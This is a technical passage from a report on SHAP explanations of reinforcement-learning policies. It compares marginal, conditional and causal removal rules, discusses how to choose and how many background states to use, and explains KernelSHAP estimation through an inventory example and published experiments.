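### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal formula was the right one all along and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse. Their simplest example is the function

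$$f(X_1,X_2)=X_1$$

which ignores *X*₂. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. In the state (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½.

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| *X*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X*₂ = 1 | ½ | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP values of *X*₁ and *X*₂** | **½ and 0** | **¼ and ¼** |

Knowing that *X*₂ = 1 reveals that *X*₁ = 1, so conditional removal gives *X*₂ half the credit even though the function never uses it. An engineer who trusted the attribution might pay to maintain a sensor that the policy does not use.

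This does not contradict the nullity axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the characteristic function *v*. Under conditional removal, *X*₂ changes *v* but not *f*. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make the same distinction and argue that the axioms should hold for *f*, because people want to understand the model. They would normally compare a decision with one chosen reference state, as this report's first inventory calculation did with (5, 5). Averaging such comparisons over random reference states gives the marginal rule.

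Janzing and colleagues also give a causal justification. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as the number of boxes on a shelf, from the number fed into the network. An analyst can type 2 into the input for stock on hand without changing the actual stock or the other inputs. Setting the known inputs by intervention therefore gives exactly the marginal formula. The only causal fact required is that the network's inputs determine its output, so the analyst doesn't need a causal model of the shop.

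Conditional removal can also give a feature's SHAP value a misleading sign. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function 100*x* + *y* when the states (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising *y* from 0 to 1 while *x* stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, yet the conditional SHAP value of *y* falls from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because *y* = 0 occurs only with *x* = 1, so it gets credit for the large contribution of *x*. A reader could wrongly conclude that increasing *y* lowers the output.

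Continuous measurements cause a more basic difficulty. If none of the explained state's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, knowing any one of them identifies the state. In each order of arrival, the first feature then receives the whole difference from the average output, and the others receive nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get equal SHAP values, whatever the model does. For a robot with eight finely measured inputs, each input would get one eighth of the difference.

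Sundararajan and Najmi observed both problems in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten, but the conditional rule gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Adding tiny noise to the data would have made all ten attributions identical. Counting nearby data points as matches avoids this, but the attributions then varied with the definition of "nearby". Analysts can instead learn the conditional distribution, but the learned distribution may introduce errors of its own.

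Janzing and colleagues tested the marginal and conditional rules on linear functions of 3 and 10 features and on a linear model of smartphone sensor data. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, which is what the marginal rule gives for a linear function. The marginal attributions were closer to this standard, but the experiments show only how far conditional attributions can depart from it, not whether it is right.

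### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal removal evaluates a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Neural networks can behave erratically on such inputs, and the marginal formula averages this behaviour into the explanation. They call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". In the inventory example, the SHAP values are (*a* − *b*)/4 and −(*a* − *b*)/4, so they depend entirely on *a* and *b*, which are both outputs in states that never occur.

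Beechey and colleagues apply this objection to policies. SHAP values measure how behaviour changes as features become known, and Beechey and colleagues argue that this change can't be interpreted if the policy is given a state that the environment does not define. They also doubt that assigning zero to unused features matters much in practice, because a neural network generally uses all its inputs at least a little.

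Their positive argument is that the conditional average is the best prediction an observer can make from the features in *C* alone. Among all guesses at an action's probability based on those features, it has the smallest expected squared error over the states that the policy visits. The characteristic function thus follows the original policy as closely as partial information allows. An observer of the inventory policy who knows only that 2 units are on hand can predict the order of 2 exactly, whereas the marginal average of 4 is wrong.

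Frye and colleagues add that marginal values can hide a dependence that matters. If the features obey a constraint, a programmer can rewrite a model to reconstruct one feature from the others instead of reading it directly. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The new network's overall marginal SHAP value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor relying on marginal values could have approved the new network even though it treated people almost exactly as before.

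Frye and colleagues also tested the rules on a task with a known answer. Each artificial data set had 10,000 points with 20 features, which normally all lay near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based detector learned to identify these outliers perfectly. An explanation of an outlier counted as wrong unless those five features had the five largest SHAP values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate. Marginal removal combined values from different points, which created new outliers during the calculation.

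This experiment favours conditional removal in two ways. The detector's task was to identify broken correlations, so a removal rule that breaks them is especially harmful. Frye and colleagues had also designed the data, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which an engineer with rollouts from a robot has to estimate.

In the same paper, Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of these ten features and recorded how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single model trained on all ten. Conditional values for an accurate model therefore show how informative the features are, and another accurate model that used the features differently would have much the same values.

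### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither the marginal nor the conditional rule is better in general. It describes marginal values as true to the model because they credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values as true to the data because they account for correlations between features.

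Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SHAP values in two tests. In the first, a model predicted the risk that a loan applicant would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model often picks one gene from a correlated group and ignores others that matter biologically.

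The loan test gave the marginal ranking an advantage, because replacing one input with its average while leaving the others alone is almost the same as marginal removal. The result is still good evidence for an applicant who can change one input to the bank's model without changing the others.

The distinction works differently for policies. In the gene test, the data came from a biological mechanism that existed before anyone trained a model. A policy helps produce its own data, so attributions that are true to the data describe how the policy behaves in its present environment and can miss a fault that this behaviour conceals. Suppose thieves take 4 units from the shelf when the state is (6, 2). The state becomes (2, 2), in which the base-stock policy orders 6 units and the absurd policy orders none. Conditional values computed from the earlier rollouts are zero for both policies and so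 don't reveal this difference, whereas the marginal values have opposite signs.

The objection about meaningless states is therefore strongest when a combination of feature values is impossible, and weaker when it is only absent from the rollouts. A theft, a broken sensor or a sudden rise in demand can produce a state that the finished policy has not visited. The agent may have visited such states during training, when it was still trying out poor actions. But a robot's gripper can never be somewhere that its joint angles rule out. An engineer who uses marginal removal can list the combinations it creates and check which could occur.

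*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that uses both the model's output and the likelihood of each input. It guarantees a feature a value of zero only if neither the output nor the likelihood depends on that feature. The attributions then add up to the difference between two products of output and likelihood, which is harder to interpret than a difference in units ordered. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of rule controversial.

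### What causal removal adds

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also uses Pearl's *do* operator, but applies it to features of the world, such as the actual stock or temperature. Changing one of these may change other features too. Janzing and colleagues instead imagine typing a new number into the network, which leaves the other inputs alone.

One example is a model that receives the season and the temperature as inputs but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle hire. Marginal removal gives identical explanations for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 °C, even though that is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal removal can give the season some credit because the season influences the temperature.

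A feature has an indirect effect when it changes the output by changing another feature. Its direct effect is the change in output it causes while the other unknown features keep their original distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects. Conditional values can include indirect effects, but they ignore the direction of causation. They would credit the season for the effect of temperature, but also credit temperature for the effect of the season, even though temperature doesn't change the season.

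To use the causal rule, an analyst has to say what causes what. The inventory example shows how much depends on this. The policy, the background states and the explained state (2, 6) are the same in every row of this table:

| Causal assumption | Stock on hand | Stock on order |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on hand determines stock on order | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stock on order determines stock on hand | +1 | −1 |
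| A third factor determines both | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, setting stock on hand to 2 makes stock on order 6, so the policy orders 2 units. Setting stock on order to 6 does not affect stock on hand, which is 2 or 6 with equal probability, so the average order is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The SHAP value of stock on hand is then ½ × (2 − 2) + ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. This is the sum of a direct effect of +1.5, because low stock on hand raises the order, and an indirect effect of −1, because it also increases stock on order.

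If a third factor causes both stock levels, setting one has no effect on the other, and the causal rule gives the marginal values. If the two stocks influence each other, it gives the conditional values. Rollouts alone cannot show which of the four assumptions is correct, because all four are compatible with the same recorded states. In a real shop, a low shelf leads to orders and deliveries refill the shelf, so the influence runs both ways over several days. A causal diagram of one morning's state does not capture that sequence.

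Causal removal can also produce off-manifold states. The calculation for the first row included one, (6, 6), because setting the stock on order did not change the stock on the shelf.

Some analysts build in causal knowledge by averaging only over feature orders in which causes precede their effects. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values violate the symmetry axiom. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature causally precedes the second, the values become 0 and ½, even if the first has no effect on the second.

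### A robot arm and a lever

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle at least 0.4 radians away. The policy was a neural network trained in two simulators, then transferred to the real arm. The reward was 0 when the lever was within 0.025 radians of the target and −1 otherwise.

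The state had eight features:

- the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints
- the opening between the gripper's two fingers
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever
- the current angle and the target angle of the lever.

Three of the four actions moved the joints, and the fourth opened or closed the gripper. Remman and colleagues recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and picked three moments to explain. In one, the arm was pushing the lever with its gripper closed. The other two came from a different episode, in which the arm grasped the lever and then pulled it. The other 13 episodes served as background data.

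For causal SHAP, they arranged the features in four levels, with causes before effects:

1. the target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances
4. the current lever angle.

Remman and colleagues assumed that features on the same level influenced one another and had no hidden common cause. They had to make two compromises because of the software. The target angle does not affect any other feature, but it needed a place in the order, so they put it first to keep the effects of other features from passing through it. The order also implied that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true.

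The two methods differed most consistently on the position of the arm. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. While the arm was pulling, the distances accounted for more than half of the total magnitude of KernelSHAP's values for three of the four actions. At the moment of grasping, however, the elbow angle had about the same values under both methods, and the wrist angle had a larger value under KernelSHAP for the wrist movement.

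Both methods gave the gripper opening the smallest values for the three joint movements during the push. Their values for the target angle were also similar at all three moments, which suggests that causal SHAP had correctly found no indirect effects for it.

Remman and colleagues preferred the causal explanations because they agreed better with human intuition. They reasoned that the policy moves the joints, and that it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. Agreement with intuition is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, but it does not establish faithfulness, because the experiment did not test whether changing or hiding a joint angle affects the actions more than changing or hiding a distance.

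Causal SHAP did not always give the more intuitive explanation. When the arm grasped the lever, KernelSHAP ranked the current lever angle highest, while causal SHAP gave it the lowest values overall. Remman and colleagues called this curious, since grasping the lever should require information about its position. They suggested that causal SHAP had shifted some of the lever angle's credit to features earlier in the causal order.

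The same mechanism probably accounts for much of the main result. Joint angles and distances carry overlapping information about the arm's position, and the chosen order credited the joint angles with their effect on the distances. Moving a joint does change the arm's distance to the lever, but the policy network could still depend mainly on the distances, as KernelSHAP's values suggest. Those values are weak evidence too, because KernelSHAP may have combined joint angles with distances that the arm could not produce in that pose.

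## Choosing the background states: which ones and how many

A SHAP value compares a decision with the policy's output in the background states, so the same decision gets different attributions when an analyst changes those states. For the inventory policy's order of 5 units in state (2, 3), the reference state (5, 5) gave SHAP values of 3 for stock on hand and 2 for stock on order. Two other references give quite different answers:

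| Reference state | Order there | Order with only stock on hand known | Order with only stock on order known | SHAP value, stock on hand | SHAP value, stock on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0 | 3 | 2 | +3 | +2 |
| (8, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| (0, 0) | 10 | 8 | 7 | −2 | −3 |

At (8, 8) the policy also orders nothing, but the shop has so much stock that lowering only one of the two numbers does not trigger an order. The inputs (2, 8) and (8, 3) still total 10 and 11. The order rises from 0 to 5 only when both features are known, so each feature gets half of the 5 units.

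The third reference, (0, 0), is an empty shop with no deliveries on the way, where the policy orders 10. An order of 5 is small by comparison, and both SHAP values become negative, with the value for stock on order now larger in magnitude. It is correct to say that low stock on hand raised the order by 3 units relative to the first reference, but relative to the third, the 2 units on the shelf lowered the order by 2.

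Analysts sometimes look for a neutral reference, such as zero or the average of every feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has one, and that the choice between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attributions. Zero can also represent an extreme condition. In the inventory example, zeros describe a shop that has run out of everything. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical processes, gives the example of fluid moving through porous rock, where a permeability of zero blocks the flow.

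### Averaging over several references

With marginal removal, the SHAP values for a set of background states are the averages of the SHAP values for each state taken alone. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved this from the linearity axiom. Let the background states be $r^1,\dots,r^K$, and let $v_{r^k}$ be the characteristic function when $r^k$ is the only reference. The marginal formula is then an average of these functions for every coalition *C*:

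$$v(C)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{r^k}(C)$$

The game is therefore a weighted sum of *K* smaller games, each with weight 1/*K*, and linearity gives

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i\left(v_{r^k}\right)$$

Suppose half of the background states are (5, 5) and half are (0, 0). Stock on hand then gets a SHAP value of (3 − 2)/2 = +0.5, and stock on order gets (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5. The two values add up to zero because the policy orders 5 units in state (2, 3) and also averages 5 units over this background.

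The proof does not apply to conditional removal, where the weights on the background states depend on the known features and so change from one coalition to the next. The result is therefore not a fixed average of comparisons with single background states.

A value of +0.5 makes stock on hand look almost irrelevant, although it contributes 3 units in one comparison and −2 in the other. Merrick and Taly found the same cancellation in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution of the five features in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons. The differences cancelled out because some references fell at busier hours and others at quieter ones.

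They suggest plotting the separate attributions, or grouping them into clusters, before relying on the mean. They tried clustering on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, to explain a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. Years of education had an average attribution of −0.01, but in a cluster containing 2.1% of the references it had −0.47 and was the main reason for the low prediction.

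The averaging result also gives a measure of sampling error. If an analyst draws *N* background states at random from a larger collection, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a feature's SHAP value is

$$\bar\phi_i\pm\frac{1.96\,s_i}{\sqrt N}$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the mean of the single-reference attributions and $s_i$ is their standard deviation. With 50 copies of (5, 5) and 50 of (0, 0), the standard deviation is about 2.5 for stock on hand, so its SHAP value is 0.5 ± 0.49. A hundred states are barely enough to establish that it is positive.

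In the bicycle example, 100 random references gave the hour an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the whole test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. Merrick and Taly noted that the official KernelSHAP software displayed a warning when a user supplied more than 100 references, because of the computing time.

### Where the background states come from

Merrick and Taly argue that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately, to match the comparison they have in mind. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, rather than with every essay in the class. For a policy, the candidates range from recorded rollouts to a single target state. This table applies six of them to the order of 5 units in state (2, 3), with marginal removal throughout:

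| Source of the background | States, equally weighted | Average order | Stock on hand | Stock on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own rollouts, quiet season (2 units sold a day) | (6, 2), (4, 4), (2, 6) | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| The policy's own rollouts, busy season (3 units sold a day) | (4, 3), (1, 6) | 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Replay buffer, filled when the base-stock level was 14 | (10, 2), (8, 4), (6, 6) | 0 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
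| An untrained policy that overstocks | any with at least 7 on hand and 8 on order | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Uniform samples | all combinations of 0 to 20 units | 0.5 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Target operating point | (5, 5) | 0 | +3 | +2 |

A background drawn from **the policy's own rollouts** shows how a decision differs from what the policy usually does. In the quiet season it usually orders 2 units, so the values +2 and +1 account for the other 3. *ShaTS* (2025), which explains alarms in industrial monitoring, similarly takes its background from training data to represent typical operation.

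Rollouts are a poor background for rare emergencies. If an emergency happens in one episode out of a hundred, ten recorded episodes have about a 90% chance of containing none. When the decision to be explained was made in an emergency, a routine background mostly shows how emergencies differ from ordinary days. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked harder in one near-collision than in others should use other near-collisions as the background. In the inventory example, the policy orders 5 on two low-stock mornings, (2, 3) and (1, 4). With (1, 4) as the background, state (2, 3) gets −1 for stock on hand and +1 for stock on order.

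*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) takes this approach with unusual electricity use, selecting background points that closely resemble the anomaly by a weighted measure of similarity. These points may resemble the anomaly too closely. In the income example, Merrick and Taly found that 55% of the background points were "irrelevant", meaning they were so similar to the person in question that every feature had an attribution close to zero.

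**A replay buffer** is a store of past experience that many training algorithms reuse. It is convenient because the states already exist, but many of them can come from outdated versions of the policy. Suppose the inventory policy had a base-stock level of 14 during most of its training. With 2 units sold a day, the morning total was then 12, and the current policy would order nothing in any of those states. With these states as the background, the attributions of +4.3 and +0.7 explain an order of 5 against an average of 0, although the current policy normally orders 2 units a day.

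*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a correction for the related problem of training an explanation model on old data. It multiplies each stored sample's contribution to the training error by

$$\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}$$

where π is the current policy and π_t is the policy that chose action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the current policy takes that action with probability 0.9 and the old one took it with probability 0.3, the sample counts three times. In a small version of Mastermind with 53 states, this reduced the error, but data from the final policy still gave better accuracy.

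The correction is approximate because it compares the probabilities of one action, but a policy's chance of reaching a state also depends on all its earlier actions. It also cannot supply states that the buffer lacks. The experiment used conditional removal and learned models, so it does not show how well the weights would work for a KernelSHAP background.

**An untrained or early policy** visits many states that a skilled one avoids. Random motor commands soon make a walking robot fall over, so a background collected this way would consist largely of falls, and being upright could get a large attribution. Such a background can be useful for studying how the finished policy reacts outside its normal range. But the attributions still describe the finished policy, evaluated in states the early policy visited, and do not explain what training changed.

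In the overstocking example, SHAP also splits the order of 5 equally whenever the references have at least 7 units on hand and at least 8 on order. With references of (20, 20), it would split the order equally both in state (0, 5), where the shelf is empty, and in state (5, 0), where no delivery is coming, so the attributions would not show which stock is low.

**Uniform samples** give every value in a range the same weight, however rare it is in practice. The inventory policy orders nothing in 386 of the 441 combinations of 0 to 20 units, so the background consists mostly of overstocked shops. The attributions would change if the analyst set the upper limit at 10 or 50 units instead. For the income model, uniform sampling gave almost all the credit to capital gains (an attribution of −0.79), even though the person, like over 90% of people in the data, had none. A uniform draw is almost never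 exactly zero, so Merrick and Taly had in effect compared this person with a population in which nearly everyone had capital gains.

**A target operating point** suits controllers that hold a system steady. An engineer can compare a balancing robot's motor command with its command when upright and still. The target has to specify every feature, however. The inventory policy aims for a total of 10 units, which (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) all satisfy:

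| Reference with 10 units in total | Stock on hand | Stock on order |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | +3 | +2 |
| (10, 0) | +6.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 10) | −1 | +6 |

The policy orders nothing in any of the three states. Someone could choose (10, 0) to blame a large order on the empty shelf, or (0, 10) to blame it on late ordering. A walking robot has no single operating point, because its joints move through a cycle. Averaging the angles over that cycle may give a pose that the robot never adopts.

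Drawing the background from **one season or operating regime** makes the comparison narrower. Against the quiet season, stock on hand has a larger SHAP value (+2) than stock on order (+1). Against the busy season, stock on order has the larger value (+1.5, compared with +0.5 for stock on hand). Both backgrounds come from the same policy. If demand rises and the analyst keeps the old background, ordinary busy mornings will look exceptional. The policy orders 3 units every day in the busy season, and the attributions will add up to +1 each time because the average order in the old background is 1 unit lower. A background that mixes the two seasons avoids this constant offset only if it mixes them in the right proportions, and its average can hide the difference between them.

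*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect unless their distribution differs substantially from that of the training data. This is reasonable when choosing between a training set and the full data set it came from, as *RelShap* does. A replay buffer and a set of final rollouts are more likely to differ, because the policy changed between them. *RelShap* also cites work by Laberge and colleagues showing that manipulating the background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations.

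### How many states are enough

After choosing a source, an analyst must decide how many states to take from it. Engelhardt and colleagues tested this question on six simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft on the Moon and moving five kinds of robot as fast as possible.

They reduced the states from ten recorded episodes of each task to backgrounds of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 states, using either random sampling or k-means clustering. K-means divides the states into *k* groups of similar states and represents each group by its centre. They then used each background to compute KernelSHAP values for 1,000 states from other episodes, and repeated every run five times.

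Their measure of error was the typical difference (the root mean square) from the SHAP values computed with 1,000 background states. They divided it by the standard deviation of the action, so that motors with different ranges were comparable. They then fitted a curve for each task and method. For the lander, for example, the error with *N* sampled states was about 0.53 × *N*^(−0.53). The fitted curves imply these errors, as percentages of one standard deviation of the action:

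| Task (number of inputs) | 5 states, sampling | 5 states, clustering | 100 states, sampling | 100 states, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (8) | 23 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (8) | 14 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Hopper (11) | 22 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d (17) | 20 | 13 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Ant (27) | 11 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

With random sampling, the fitted exponents ranged from −0.44 to −0.60, so the error fell roughly as 1/√*N*, as expected for an average over random references. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many states. Tasks with more inputs did not need more background states. Clustering gave smaller errors in all six tasks, and the error also fell faster in every task except Ant, where the rate was about the same. Clustering took tens of seconds, compared with hours for computing the SHAP values, so Engelhardt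 and colleagues recommend it.

They also concluded that 5 or more background states should be enough, based on the criterion that the error be substantially smaller than the standard deviation of the SHAP values. That criterion is adequate for seeing the main pattern, and in their plots only the results for a single background state clearly differed from the others. It is too lenient for ranking features with similar SHAP values. If two features have true SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.25, an error of 0.10 can easily reverse their order.

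The 1,000 reference states came from the same ten episodes as the smaller backgrounds, so the experiment shows how quickly the attributions converge as the background grows, but not whether those ten episodes were the right comparison. Attributions computed from larger and larger samples of the inventory policy's replay buffer would also converge, to +4.3 and +0.7, even though that buffer is outdated.

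#### Why rankings can still change

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, found much less stability in a medical model. They trained a small neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions, to predict which patients would die. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random samples of training patients and used each as the background to compute SHAP values for 13,476 other patients with DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

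The SHAP values became steadier as the background grew. For age, their variance across the samples, summed over all patients, fell from 153 with 100 background patients to 11 with 1,000. The rankings of the variables stabilised more slowly. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between samples using two scores, both equal to 1 for perfect agreement. The Jaccard index, which measures whether a quarter contains the same variables, rose from 0.87 to 0.92 on average. An adapted BLEU score, which measures whether neighbouring variables are in the same order, rose from only 0.43 to 0.64.

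Variables in the middle of the ranking were the least stable. Even with 1,000 background patients, the BLEU score was 0.48 for the second quarter, against 0.66 for the top quarter and 0.82 for the bottom one. An analyst could therefore trust a claim that a variable was among the most important more than a claim that it ranked seventh rather than eighth. The study covered one data set and one network.

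Its results are compatible with Engelhardt's, because a small numerical error can change a ranking when several features have similar values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, demonstrated this on models that classify people from tables of data. They explained the same predictions five times, with a new random background of 100 rows each time. For a neural network that predicted serious loan arrears from ten features, the SHAP values differed little by their numerical criterion, but the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller data sets, it differed in only about 4% and 6%. The set of three top features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows, but in only 19% with 1,600.

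#### When clustering gives a stable but different answer

Hwang and colleagues also tested k-means. Its results varied much less between runs but were often further from those obtained with the entire training set as background. For a decision tree predicting loan arrears, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random sampling. Agreement between k-means runs is therefore weak evidence that they match the full-background result.

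Clustering can change the SHAP values because a cluster's centre can produce a different output from the states it replaces. For example, with a background of (0, 0) and (10, 10), the SHAP values for state (2, 3) are +0.25 for stock on hand (the average of −2 and 2.5) and −0.25 for stock on order (the average of −3 and 2.5). With a single cluster centre at (5, 5), they are +3 and +2. Engelhardt's robots may respond smoothly enough for centres to work well, whereas a decision tree changes its output in jumps. Neither study tested this explanation, so an engineer should compare clustered and sampled backgrounds for the policy in question.

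The weights of the clusters also affect the SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues report that KernelSHAP weights each centre by the size of its cluster, whereas their version of Permutation SHAP, another estimator, gave all centres equal weight. Suppose 99 mornings are at (4, 4) and one emergency is at (0, 0). With two clusters weighted by size, the SHAP values for state (2, 3) are +1.96 for stock on hand and +0.96 for stock on order. With equal weights they are 0 and −1, because the one emergency counts as much as the 99 ordinary mornings.

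Baniecki and colleagues' method, *Compress Then Explain*, avoids artificial centres by selecting a small set of real rows that together resemble the full data. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, it reduced disagreement about the top feature from 43% to 32% for the loan-arrears network, but slightly increased disagreement on the two smaller data sets.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background states, so Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a trial run with 100 states and then using as many as the available computing time allows. An engineer who only needs to find the few dominant sensors can use far fewer states than one who wants to publish a complete ranking.

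### What to disclose

*OperatorSHAP* advises researchers to report the baseline with the attributions, because attributions mean different things under different baselines. A quality score can't replace this disclosure. In the paper's tests, switching between a zero baseline and a mean baseline made no meaningful difference to the faithfulness scores, even though the two can produce unrelated attributions.

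The average output φ₀ is not sufficient either. It is 0 for (5, 5), for (8, 8) and for the outdated replay buffer, which give three different explanations of the same order. Readers need enough detail to reconstruct the comparison:

- the source of the states, including the version of the policy, the number of episodes, and conditions such as the season or level of demand
- the number of states and how the analyst selected them, with the cluster weights if there were clusters
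- the removal rule and the average output φ₀
- the spread of each feature's attributions over the individual references, especially if some are positive and others negative
- how much the values and rankings change with a fresh set of episodes and with another plausible background.

Fresh episodes are necessary because the confidence interval only covers the error from sampling from a fixed collection. If the ten recorded episodes were unusually calm, drawing more states from them would narrow the interval around the wrong value. For repeated runs, Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the median and range of each feature's attribution, along with the range of its rank.

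For the inventory policy, a short statement would be enough: "The policy ordered 5 units, compared with an average of 2 over three quiet-season mornings. These mornings, (6, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 6), came from rollouts of the current policy and were weighted equally. With marginal removal, stock on hand contributed +2 units (ranging from 0 to +4 across the three mornings) and stock on order contributed +1 (ranging from −1 to +3). Against busy-season mornings, stock on hand contributed +0.5 and stock on order +1.5."

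## Estimating the values: sampling, network shortcuts and learned explainers

Once an analyst has chosen the output, the removal rule and the background states, every coalition has a definite value, and the SHAP values follow by arithmetic. The inventory policy required only four coalition values, but a robot's policy can require millions, so analysts usually estimate its SHAP values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms for doing this. Those that work for any model use random sampling, while those built for one type of model are much faster but require extra assumptions.

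### When exact computation is possible

Each feature is either known or unknown, so every additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, and *n* features make 2ⁿ. With marginal removal and *K* background states, the policy has to process up to 2ⁿ × *K* inputs for each explained state. This table assumes 100 background states and a computer that can run the policy a million times per second:

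| Task | Features | Coalitions | Policy runs per explained state | Time for 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 256 | 25,600 | 26 seconds |
| Hopper | 11 | 2,048 | 204,800 | 3.4 minutes |
| Walker2d | 17 | 131,072 | 13.1 million | 3.6 hours |
| Ant | 27 | 134 million | 13.4 billion | 155 days |

At that speed, sampling is unnecessary for the first two tasks. Extra motors don't require more runs, because each run of the network returns all the motor commands.

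Exact Shapley values are harder to calculate when features are removed conditionally or when the explanation is of returns. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, exact values for action probabilities and value estimates were feasible for domains as large as a version of Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states. For returns, the largest feasible version had 8 features and 53 states, because every combination of state and coalition requires its own expected return.

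### KernelSHAP: a regression on coalitions

KernelSHAP needs only the policy's outputs, so it works for any policy. To explain one state, it takes five steps:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, build hybrid states that keep the known features and copy the unknown ones from the background states.
3. Run the policy on the hybrid states and average its outputs. This average is the coalition's value, *v(C)*.
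4. Fit a linear model that predicts *v(C)* from which features are known.
5. Read off the model's coefficients, which are the estimated SHAP values.

The linear model's inputs are 1 for a known feature and 0 for an unknown one, so a coefficient measures the effect of learning a feature's value, not the slope of the policy's response to that feature.

With every coalition included, the regression minimises

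$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq C\subsetneq F} w(C)\Bigl(v(C)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(C)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

The weight would be infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP makes the model match those two values exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients equal the Shapley values. For eight features, the weights are:

| Known features | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of total weight, all coalitions of this size |
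|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 8 of each size | 0.125 | 22% for each size |
| 2 or 6 | 28 of each size | 0.021 | 13% for each size |
| 3 or 5 | 56 of each size | 0.0083 | 10% for each size |
| 4 | 70 | 0.0063 | 10% |

When KernelSHAP samples coalitions, it can draw them with probabilities proportional to these weights and then count every draw equally.

The inventory policy shows how the regression works. In state (2, 3) with reference (8, 8), the policy orders 5 units when both stocks are known and nothing otherwise. The two SHAP values must add up to 5, and each one-feature coalition has weight ½, so KernelSHAP minimises

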